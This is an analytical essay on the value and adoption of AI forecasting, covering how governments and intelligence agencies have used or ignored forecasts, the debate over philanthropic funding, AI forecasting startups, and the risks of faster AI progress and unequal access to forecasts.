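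AI timelines still affect how much risk there is to reduce. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. Suppose a ministry considers only these two scenarios and thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. Its overall estimate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. If rapid progress is really 50% likely, the estimate should be 6%. The tendency to underestimate AI progress would have given the ministry less than half the right estimate, even if both conditional forecasts were perfect.

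Experts in the same survey also estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. An AI company that had taken the 25% as its chance of losing customers to a government order would have been badly prepared.

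## Do decision-makers act on forecasts?

A forecast only helps a decision-maker if it could lead her to choose differently. Suppose a regulator can prevent a harm of 100 by imposing a safeguard that costs 10. She should impose it if the chance of harm is above 10%. Her own estimate is 20%, so she plans to impose it. If an AI forecast raises her estimate to 30%, her decision stays the same. If the forecast lowers her estimate to 5%, she drops the safeguard, saving 10 and accepting an expected harm of 5, so she is better off by 5 on average.

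She can work out what the forecast is worth before she sees it. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being 30% and a 40% chance of being 5%, which averages to her current estimate of 20%. Only the lower number would change her choice, so the forecast is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. If she has only a one in four chance of following it, it is worth 0.5.

A more accurate system can even be worth less to her. A second system might give 12% five times out of six and 60% the rest of the time, which also averages 20%. If both systems are calibrated, the second improves her expected Brier score by 0.032 and the original by only 0.015. But both of the second system's forecasts are above 10%, so she imposes the safeguard either way, and the system is worth nothing for this decision.

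The value of a forecast therefore depends on its accuracy, how close the decision is to a threshold, and whether decision-makers use it. Developers have improved accuracy rapidly, but governments have had much less success in getting officials to use forecasts, despite trying since at least 2010.

### The US intelligence community's prediction market

In 2010 the US intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network, where staff traded points on geopolitical questions. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates ever cited the market.

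No agency adopted the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's forecasting tournament, had little more influence than the market. The agencies circulated its training materials, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use its type of forecast in a finished report.

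Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to turn such experiments into permanent programmes, then sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Many of the professionals mentioned more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
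| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers can't act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the forecasters' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

One interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear a system that recorded where they had been wrong. Another, an analyst, had assumed that the market was for "people who were bored" and had no real job. A third argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. She would be right about the regulator's safeguard if it cost 10, but if it cost 30, the regulator's choice would depend on which probability was correct.

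Most of those who complained about lack of interest thought one senior "champion" could fix it by asking to see the forecasts, which would give analysts a reason to cite them. Sixty percent of all interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared analysts would treat this as a formality.

The people who gave these opinions mostly met the researchers through forecasting projects, so they may be too quick to blame the bureaucracy. The analysts' doubts about accuracy also had some basis. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, but the reports gave their forecasts in words, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities implied. *Too soon to tell* (2019) adds that the market's forecasters had chosen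 to take part and could update their forecasts, while analysts often have to answer an urgent request once. The market may well have been more accurate, but analysts who doubted this weren't necessarily trying to protect their own role.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The British government launched a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that in the tournament's first year, 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies made more than 10,000 forecasts. They came from 41 departments and several allied countries, and about 200 of them took part regularly. They could use only public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date.

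According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the British government didn't publish the results of its forecasting programme, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts were or whether anyone used them. It is also unclear whether the programme still exists. A former Treasury adviser says the UK has closed its internal forecasting market, but in January 2026 the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports intelligence assessment across government, still listed "crowd forecasting initiatives" among its projects.

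The RAND Forecasting Initiative was previously called INFER, which replaced a Georgetown University programme called Foretell in 2022. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with the company Cultivate Labs. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided the seed funding. INFER listed the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department among the organisations it supported.

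The think tank RAND relaunched the programme in September 2024, aiming to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on critical US policy questions (RAND, 2024). Several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public contributed forecasts to the platform and its predecessors, and RAND used these forecasts to inform its research and policy analysis. RAND has since ended the programme and kept the website as an archive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* had proposed it as a possible host for a revived intelligence community programme.

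Companies have had similar trouble. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the mixed record of prediction markets at Google and elsewhere. A veteran of the Good Judgment Project writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that most of the few organisations that tried these methods gave them up.

The entrepreneur whose company built RAND's platform has worked with more than 150 organisations over 20 years. He says that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. In his experience, managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and ignored those that would have required them to admit a mistake or give up some control. He has an obvious interest in clearing his software of blame, but his admission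 that many customers didn't use it is fairly credible because it doesn't help him sell it.

### Has $100 million bought any better decisions?

Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without producing demonstrably better decisions. Donations to other causes, he says, have freed hens from cages and saved people from malaria. He thinks donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few huge successes should stop when those successes don't appear. He also thinks forecasting survives because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

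Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. But his total is rough. He added up figures from grant spreadsheets, and agreed to correct his essay after the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation he had listed, denied receiving millions of dollars.

An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, replied that it was too early to judge and that Abramovitch had lumped together very different kinds of spending. Helping an institution build good habits of judgement may be worthwhile even if further work on making forecasts more precise isn't. The employee doubts that any important institution would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%.

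The arithmetic mostly supports this. If the safeguard costs 64 and the harm is still 100, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 63% won't act, though she should if the true chance is 65%. Her mistake raises the expected loss by only 1, from 64 for the safeguard to 65 in expected harm. Small errors can only change choices near the threshold, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. The exception is a decision with enormous stakes, where even 1% of the possible harm is large.

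The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that much of the institute's influence is confidential, and said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models and advised senior US national security officials. The public evidence includes citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and in major newspapers, which show only that someone found the forecasts worth mentioning.

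The best public example of a forecast linked to a decision is a call for grant proposals. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks. The results also suggested that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. The chief executive says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. But Coefficient Giving might have invited them anyway. It is also unusually sympathetic to forecasting, and its Forecasting Fund alone spent $15.9 million on it in 2025.

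### What confidential evidence can establish

People who have seen the confidential evidence that forecasts influenced decisions may have good reason to believe it, but everyone else has to rely on the word of someone whose organisation depends on grants. Suppose an institute would claim hidden influence 90% of the time if its forecasts had changed important decisions, and 60% of the time if officials had only listened politely. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, on hearing the claim, raise the probability of real influence from 50% to 60%. The claim is therefore some evidence of influence, but it wouldn't justify much new spending by itself.

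The lack of public examples is at most weak evidence against forecasting, because companies and security agencies would ask for secrecy even if the advice had been very useful. A funder could learn more by appointing an independent evaluator to interview decision-makers under a confidentiality agreement. The evidence would be better still if decision-makers wrote down their intended choice before seeing the forecast, because people find it hard to remember what they would have done without it.

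Even proof that forecasts influenced decisions wouldn't show that the decisions got better. One critic replied to the chief executive that AI companies' scaling policies are poor, and that superforecasters' advice might have made them worse because superforecasters underestimate the risk of extinction. The chief executive answered that the work was mostly about biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and experts have tended to agree. That answers part of the objection, but both groups could still be wrong about those risks.

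The Swift Centre's head agrees with Abramovitch that funders misallocated most of the money, but he says they should have paid people to work with decision-makers instead of funding platforms and research. He says the centre has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. A former Treasury adviser, he says officials often need help working out which questions to ask, and a minister's staff may cut a bare percentage from a briefing because it is too technical. He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells the kind of help he recommends, but the American interviewees, who had no such interest, largely shared his diagnosis.

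### Cheaper forecasts and the same officials

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. If each unit in the regulator's example is $1,000, the forecast is worth $2,000, which is too little to justify a $10,000 human panel but easily justifies an $8 AI forecast. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the regulator would follow it, the forecast would be worth $20, still more than the AI forecast costs. AI could therefore supply forecasts for thousands of small decisions for which nobody would have convened a panel.

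Officials will still have little time to read forecasts, though. Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* imagines an official who must recommend a course of action within 48 hours and can spare only a quarter of an hour for the briefing paper. She can't read a thousand forecasts a week. Constant updating could help if the software interrupted her only when it mattered. For example, an AI forecaster could estimate the chance of harm every morning and alert the regulator only when it crossed 10%.

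AI forecasters can also use private documents, which decision-makers have told the Forecasting Research Institute is especially important to them. But the intelligence community's prediction market ran on a classified network and reports still hardly ever cited it, which suggests that using private documents won't be enough to get decision-makers to act on forecasts.

Explaining a forecast addresses a real complaint about missing rationales, and Hindustan Times calls the ability to do so useful for persuading decision-makers. However, only 8% of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees blamed lack of transparency. Explanations may do more to overcome lack of interest, since one interviewee said policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. But they don't help when an analyst has no professional reason to use the forecast.

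In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden gives two reasons to think that AI forecasting will catch on more easily than human forecasting did. He guesses that human forecasting methods were useful, but not enough for an outsider using them to outcompete an experienced professional, so they could only spread as professionals slowly changed their habits. People already measure AI systems numerically, so scoring an AI's probabilities requires no such change. He also expects AI to gain so many other advantages over human experts that organisations will have strong incentives to switch.

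The first reason explains why developers will score their forecasts, but not why a minister would look at the scores. The second is stronger where people who ignore good advice lose out to competitors. One of Preseen's founders says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. A fund that ignores a good forecast loses money to one that doesn't, often within weeks, while a ministry may not discover its mistake for years, and by then the minister responsible may have left. Finnveden himself writes that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs and won't disappear automatically. He also expects more friction in working with governments, and tentatively suggests improving the tools elsewhere first.

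AI could still change the politics a little, because if anyone can buy a similar forecast for $8, an opposition politician can ask why the minister ignored it. But cheap forecasts also make it easier to reword a question until the answer is convenient. Suppose one in ten wordings of a question produces a number that supports the minister's plan. If her staff try 20 independent wordings, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that does. The entrepreneur behind RAND's platform wants more research on leaders committing in advance to how a forecast will affect their decision. If leaders also committed to the question's wording, it would be much harder to search for a convenient answer.

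People may also miss some of the benefits of forecasting when an AI does it for them. In his Arabic-language column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the economist Tim Harford compares AI forecasting to having a language model write an essay. The person who asked for the essay misses out on the thinking, however good the result. He points to research by Philip Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. When the Founders Pledge employee investigated a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone there valued writing questions and exposing disagreements more than the forecasts themselves. An AI could support that process by drafting questions for officials to argue about, but a team that only reads the AI's forecast will miss most of the benefit.

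### Governments with AI forecasters in 2026

In February 2026 RAND completed an AI system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. For The Economist's article *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. It had no access to classified intelligence for this forecast, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs, though people usually do when a government agency commissions a forecast. RAND's head of prediction technology called the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long sought. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is developing a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry. The hub will use images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras.

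The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop. This shows that governments and companies will pay for AI forecasts. But the US intelligence community paid for a prediction market for ten years, so a contract is weak evidence that anyone will change a decision.

Some in the field are trying to fit forecasts into officials' existing work. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that intelligence analysts would make better judgements if forecasting methods matched the structured techniques analysts already use. This might avoid some of the resistance that interviewees described, because analysts could treat the forecast as part of their own work.

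### Do people with AI forecasts decide better?

Several experiments show that AI advice changes people's forecasts, often for the better. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some people had an assistant that gave advice modelled on superforecasters, others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. When the researchers excluded one question with unusual results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% compared with the control group, and the overconfident one improved it by 29%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a capable model to consult, although the analysis was exploratory and covered only five questions.

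In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants played city managers who made a forecast, could get advice from an AI or a human expert, and then gave a final forecast. In one part of the experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so the revisions showed how much people relied on it once they had it. In another part, participants had to enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI, which tested whether they would bother to consult it. Busy officials also have to choose whether to seek advice, so an experiment that shows it to everyone may overstate its influence.

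Even someone who consults the AI and mostly believes it may not change her decision. If the regulator starts at 20%, hears an AI forecast of 5% and moves 60% of the way towards it, she ends up at 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11%. If the AI is right, her estimate is much better, but it is still above the 10% threshold, so she still imposes the safeguard. In an experiment that measured only her accuracy, this would count as a success.

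People don't seem to dismiss advice just because it comes from a machine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from an earlier experiment in which people received the same advice under different labels. They changed their minds about as much when the advice was labeled "AI" as when it was labeled "human". The participants were ordinary people doing everyday tasks, though, and an official whose career depends on her expertise may react differently.

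*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments on how an AI's prediction affects people's choices in situations such as a job interview. It warns that trust in the AI can reduce the range of futures people think about, which would be a serious drawback for a ministry that wants to prepare for surprises.

An AI's own accuracy may also be a poor guide to how much it helps people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), researchers showed 300 people, in three groups, different versions of an AI's probabilities, including an overly cautious one and a well-calibrated one, and compared people's calibration before and after. As the title indicates, a miscalibrated AI can improve human calibration, perhaps because an overcautious adviser offsets people's overconfidence. If so, training an AI only on its own score may not produce the one that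 most improves its users' judgement.

AI may be most useful where the alternative is a guess. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans for economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' cut-off dates. The forecasts did much better than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. An official choosing between job-training schemes often has no trial to consult, so an AI forecast only has to be more accurate than her own estimate to be useful. Researchers can also score forecasts of a policy's effects when the policy is tested in a randomised trial, which they can't do for a national law.

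None of these results shows that officials with AI forecasts make better decisions in practice. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains how researchers could test this. It recommends measuring whether farmers change their plans rather than measuring their harvests, which also depend on the weather that follows. If the forecasts are calibrated and the decisions matter, the number of farmers who change a decision is a lower bound on the number who benefit.

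The same approach would make a trial with regulators much easier. Suppose each regulator faces a separate harm with a true chance of 5%, and all of them would impose the safeguard if they didn't see a forecast. Of those who see a forecast, 40% drop the safeguard. This saves 2 per regulator on average, but a few of those who drop it will lose 100. Researchers would need nearly 200 regulators in the forecast group before the expected saving reached twice its standard error, but they could detect the change in choices with about 15 in each group.

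An economist who joined the dispute over Abramovitch's essay is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. Such a trial can quickly show whether officials act on forecasts. But a changed decision only counts as an improvement if the forecasts are calibrated, and nobody has a track record showing that forecasts about the next decade are calibrated.

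## Would good AI forecasters arrive just as soon without a special effort?

Developers can use accuracy scores to train AI forecasters, and customers can use the same scores to compare products. These scores are the main reason to put forecasting first, but they are also a reason to expect investors to pay for it anyway, because a company that can prove its forecasts are accurate can charge for them. A donor who spends a million dollars on a better forecaster may only get it built a few weeks before a hedge fund would have paid for it. Investors have less reason to fund a tool that helps people think about moral questions, because its developers would struggle to show buyers that it works.

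### The companies and their customers

Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Ben Day founded Mantic in London in 2024. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports the company raised $4 million in its first funding round, partly from the investment arm of DRW, a trading firm. In September 2026, days after its system came second in the Metaculus Cup, Mantic announced another $25 million. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), the investors included Microsoft's venture fund. One investor said companies and government agencies had shown interest, and some already used the system in their work. He said hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager because they could make money from the forecasts immediately.

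Other startups are seeking similar customers. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million to forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) explains why his firm led Preseen's first major funding round. His examples of institutions that depend on forecasts include investment funds and reinsurers, which price political risk in countries that nobody on their staff has visited. FutureSearch sells research to leading AI companies and forecasts to the public, and has raised about $5.8 million, according to Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?* (2026).

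Funding for Mantic, Sooth Labs and FutureSearch totals about $85 million, if Sooth Labs gets all it was seeking. That is roughly nine times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning combined. EA Funds, another grant-maker, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that will support some forecasting but focus mainly on AI safety and governance.

Two companies that build general models, xAI and Google DeepMind, have also entered ForecastBench, though xAI's entry needed so little special work that it is better evidence of Grok's ability than of a commitment to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten argues that little stops larger companies from copying the startups, and predicts that ChatGPT and Claude will eventually offer similar forecasts. If so, the public will get good forecasters even if every startup fails.

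However, some of the progress since 2024 may be the result of earlier special efforts rather than the market. Shevlane told CNA that he had the idea for Mantic because he needed help predicting world events relevant to AI. Coefficient Giving paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. Grants also support work at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose rankings startups use to attract investors. But this is a stronger argument for past grants than for new ones, because investors are now interested.

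### How long does a lead last?

Metaculus compared the five best AI forecasters in its autumn 2025 tournament with a plain system that used the same underlying model. The plain system could already read the news, and it combined five forecasts on each question. More elaborate scaffolding added 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolding was worth between

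5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months and 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months

of general progress. This is where Metaculus' estimate of nine months comes from. The estimate may be too high, since some of the five best systems probably had good luck as well as good scaffolding. On the other hand, several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that it was too low.

Results from ForecastBench are roughly similar. Bastani and colleagues report that the best AI score improved by 0.015 Brier points in the year to October 2025. At that rate, Cassi's gain of nearly 0.01 from adjusting its forecasts towards market prices equals about eight months of general progress.

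A lead this long lasts only if the scaffolding helps the next model as much as it helps today's. Suppose it adds 8 points now. If it adds 8 points to next year's model too, the scaffolding's developer will stay about nine months ahead of people who use the plain model. But next year's model may already search widely and check base rates without being prompted to. If the scaffolding then adds only 4 points, the lead will shrink to about four and a half months.

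The evidence is mixed on how quickly this happens. When xAI's simple system tied with Cassi's, it was running an early version of a new model, which may have made up for the missing scaffolding. Cassi then improved how its system gathers and organises information, and the system was ahead by July 2026, though luck may explain the gap. Metaculus offers developers a basic template, which has often finished in the top five but has started to fall behind as other developers have improved their scaffolding.

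A donor who funds another team can't expect to gain nine months, because startups and hobbyists such as Jeffrey Liang, the winner of the Metaculus Cup, already provide that lead. If the new team improved on the best existing system by half a point per question, the donor would gain the equivalent of about 17 days of general progress.

### Finnveden's test for lasting work

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden offers a two-part test for whether work on epistemic tools will last. The work should make use of growing computing power instead of hand-written rules, because general methods with enough computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. It should also not be something that others will do better because they have more money and stronger incentives.

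Hand-built scaffolding fails the first half of the test. For example, a developer might program a system to find a base rate, argue both sides and then give a probability, but Finnveden expects future AI forecasters to decide for themselves when to look for base rates. Improving AI agents in general fails the second half, because AI companies already have huge incentives to do it.

In 2024, Finnveden thought that having AI write and resolve forecasting questions would pass both halves of the test. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic has since used language models to write its training questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also automated the process, and published the questions and their OpenForecaster model. So within two years, companies and academics were doing much of what Finnveden had recommended. Question-writing is still a good use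 of computing power, but it is now much harder to argue that a donor has to pay for it.

The same is true of some of his other ideas. He wanted better forecasting benchmarks, and several now exist. He also wanted forecasting projects inside AI companies, and the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind suggest that at least two companies have started work. But his proposal to train models only on old text, so that developers can test them on long-range questions, seems to have attracted less commercial interest, since traders don't need a system with a proven record over thirty years.

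Finnveden also sees some value in improvements that don't last. People who work on them learn skills they can use on later models, and a good demonstration might persuade governments and AI companies to invest. But he wasn't sure that a forecasting demonstration would sway them more than their general sense of how clever the models are. Liang's win has since provided a striking demonstration of AI forecasting.

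### When a few months could matter

Forethought answers the market objection by arguing that even a small speed-up could matter if it changes which of two capabilities arrives first. A system that stops people from making pandemic viruses is much more useful if it is ready before AI can help design them.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years, and the tool that would prevent it is due in 18 months. Bringing the tool forward by three months helps only if the danger arrives during those three months, and the chance of that is 3/36, or about 8%. If the danger would cost $10 billion, the speed-up is worth about $830 million on average. Bringing the tool forward by just 17 days is still worth about $155 million.

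Those figures are based on the assumption that the tool prevents the danger as soon as it exists, which is unrealistic for a forecaster. A forecast helps only if someone uses it to make a decision, such as whether to let AI systems run most of a company's research. The forecaster has to be ready long enough before that decision for the company to test it, learn to trust it and act on its forecasts. The obstacles that have kept officials from using human forecasts could easily take up any months gained.

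A special effort also can't speed up the arrival of good short-range forecasters, because they are already here. We don't yet know when AI will be good at forecasting the effects of a law, or events ten years away. Investors have shown less interest in those abilities, so a special effort might bring them forward by more than 17 days.

Forethought also points out that a donor can usually speed up a helpful tool without anyone's permission, while slowing down a dangerous capability may require agreement between rival companies or governments. So even a modest benefit from speeding up forecasting could be easier to achieve than a larger one from a treaty.

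### Forethought's four levers

Forethought describes four ways to speed up a particular AI application, and all four apply to forecasting.

Developers can improve both the data and the tests, and Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly. Plenty of forecasting tests already use public questions, but when Metaculus reviewed about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, it found none that tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions using its private documents. A ministry might ask whether a new computer system will be ready on time, and an AI trained mostly on public text could be much worse at this than its tournament record suggests.

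They can also improve scaffolding and specialised training. Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but argues that it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period. That is a reason to wait, because tuning a system in the months before a major treaty negotiation could be more useful than tuning it now.

A third way to speed up progress in AI forecasting is to direct more computing power to it. Mantic trained an open model because outsiders can't freely retrain the most capable ones. As far as Mantic knew in March 2026, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. If a leading AI company did so, it might improve forecasting more than a dozen outside teams could by writing better scaffolding. It might do this for commercial reasons, but a company with limited computing power may think coding is a better investment.

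The last lever is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. Forethought's examples include building a better interface, establishing a trusted brand, and protecting privacy for users who can't share their data. This work is less likely to become obsolete when a new model comes out. For example, once a security agency has approved a safe way to give an AI forecaster its documents, it can keep using that method when it replaces the model.

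### Once the tools are easy to build

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Forethought published in 2026, considers what will happen when AI can do most of the research and programming needed to make an epistemic tool. Anyone with enough computing power could then quickly build a strong one. But it would still be difficult to get people to trust the right tools, and to make tools reliable on questions whose answers are hard to check.

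Forecasting needs less help with these problems than most applications do. Forethought thinks that automated research could improve forecasters without serious trouble over what counts as a good answer, that there is probably appetite for investment, and that a clear track record would encourage adoption. It is much more worried about AI for conceptual research, because people may reward a satisfying explanation even if it is wrong. It also worries that an untrustworthy tool for tracking misinformation could become too popular to replace. This weakens the case for putting forecasting first, especially because Forethought strongly favours work on epistemic tools in general.

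Forethought does suggest one investment in forecasting, which is to build better data infrastructure, such as models trained only on old text. It also recommends starting early on work that happens at human speed, because more AI labour later may not speed it up much.

The best answer to the claim that forecasting research can wait until AI makes it cheap seems to be that some records can't be made later. A copy of the web saved today will let researchers test forecasters in 2030 without worrying that someone has since edited the pages. If a panel of skilled people records its ten-year forecasts now, researchers can compare future AI systems with it in 2036, whereas people who make those forecasts in 2030 will already know what happened in the first four years.

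Early work could also affect which tools people trust. Forethought fears that a mediocre product could win users first, then keep them by recommending itself over its rivals. Forecasting has some protection from this because a single tournament, or at least several, can show which system is more accurate. Tournaments can't show this for long-range questions, so people might keep using a familiar brand for years without good evidence that it was accurate.

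### What the market undersupplies

Traders pay for a forecast because other people don't have it. Once a company publishes the forecast, prices adjust and traders lose their advantage, so the company's most eager customers have a reason to want secrecy. People who would benefit from a public forecast may each have too little at stake to pay for it. Suppose it costs $5,000 to research a forecast of next winter's flu and keep it up to date, and 100,000 people would each be $1 better off from it. The forecast is worth 20 times what it costs, but none of them would buy it alone. A FutureSearch researcher proposed a public collection of AI forecasts, which would depend on grants for much the same reason.

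Prediction markets partly solve this problem. When an AI trader bets on its forecast, the price moves and everyone can see it. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to make forecasting so cheap that markets could cover far more questions, including some submitted by ordinary people. But someone still has to put up money for the AI systems to win. Sports fans put it up for sports, but it's less clear who would for questions about an AI treaty.

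Companies also have little incentive to get better at long-range forecasting, because a customer who buys a forecast for 2036 can't tell whether it was any good until long after the contract ends. Policy forecasts attract more interest, but customers may want different forecasts from the ones a government needs. The American company that buys regulatory scenarios from Mantic wants to know which rules are coming, while a legislator needs to know what the rules would do.

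Companies like independent public tests when they do well, as Mantic's funding announcement shows, but have no reason to pay for one that would expose their product's weaknesses. ForecastBench allows anonymous entries, so a company that does badly can avoid embarrassment. Good Judgment complains that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards short horizons and public data, while its own clients ask about new situations where data is scarce. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but the criticism matches how the test works.

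Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should evaluate epistemic tools instead of building them. Evaluation costs less and gives richer companies a reason to improve whatever the tests measure. For example, Hindustan Times reports that Metaculus' competition for AI systems had a prize pool of $50,000, compared with the $25 million that Mantic raised. A similar prize for forecasting the results of unpublished policy trials could direct some of that investment towards policy questions.

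Rich governments can buy forecasts, and the British government has already hired Mantic. Opposition parties, small countries' regulators and parliamentary committees are less attractive customers. They can afford a few dollars for a public question, but perhaps not a secure system that can read confidential documents. Even if they do nothing, they will get better forecasts as ordinary AI systems improve. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these systems are 9 to 12 months behind the specialised ones. That delay hardly matters for most decisions, but it could leave a regulator at a disadvantage when dealing with an AI company that has the best system.

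### Faster AI progress and private advantage

Work on forecasting could make AI more capable in general. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on other tests. This improvement seems fairly harmless, since a model whose confidence matches its accuracy is probably safer to use.

It would be more worrying if AI got much better at forecasting the results of AI research, which it can already do to some extent. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving a model, and 10 of them work. If it tests them all, it runs 10 experiments for each success. If an AI forecaster picks out 30 ideas that include 8 of the good ones, the company needs fewer than four experiments for each success. Funding a test of this skill might help people anticipate faster AI progress, but it might also help cause it.

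Most work on forecasting is much less likely to have this effect. Mantic adapts models that other companies build, and those companies spend far more on general progress than anyone spends on forecasting. Finnveden also leaves out a project on how to train models mostly on text written by other models, because it would be too useful for AI in general. AI companies already have strong reasons to work on that. So a donor who avoids paying for what AI companies would do anyway will also avoid much of the risk of speeding them up.

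The other risk is that good forecasts will mainly help people who are already powerful. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders said that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets, leaving ordinary investors little chance of making a profit. He was also "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought describes how such an advantage could grow. Whoever has the best forecasts can gain money or political power from them, then use some of it to get even better forecasts.

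Forecasting accuracy may have a limit. Hindustan Times notes that weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. If politics has a similar limit, the leading forecasters will eventually stop improving and the others will catch up. But they may not catch up in everything, because an advantage can also come from speed or private information. Mantic, for example, already gives its AI paywalled specialist data.

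A special effort could reduce or increase this inequality. A grant that improves a system sold only to hedge funds would increase it. Publishing a model, as Chandak and colleagues did, lets a small country's regulator use it, but also lets traders and hostile governments build on it. Publishing forecasts instead of the model is safer in one respect, because nobody can use them to answer thousands of private questions.
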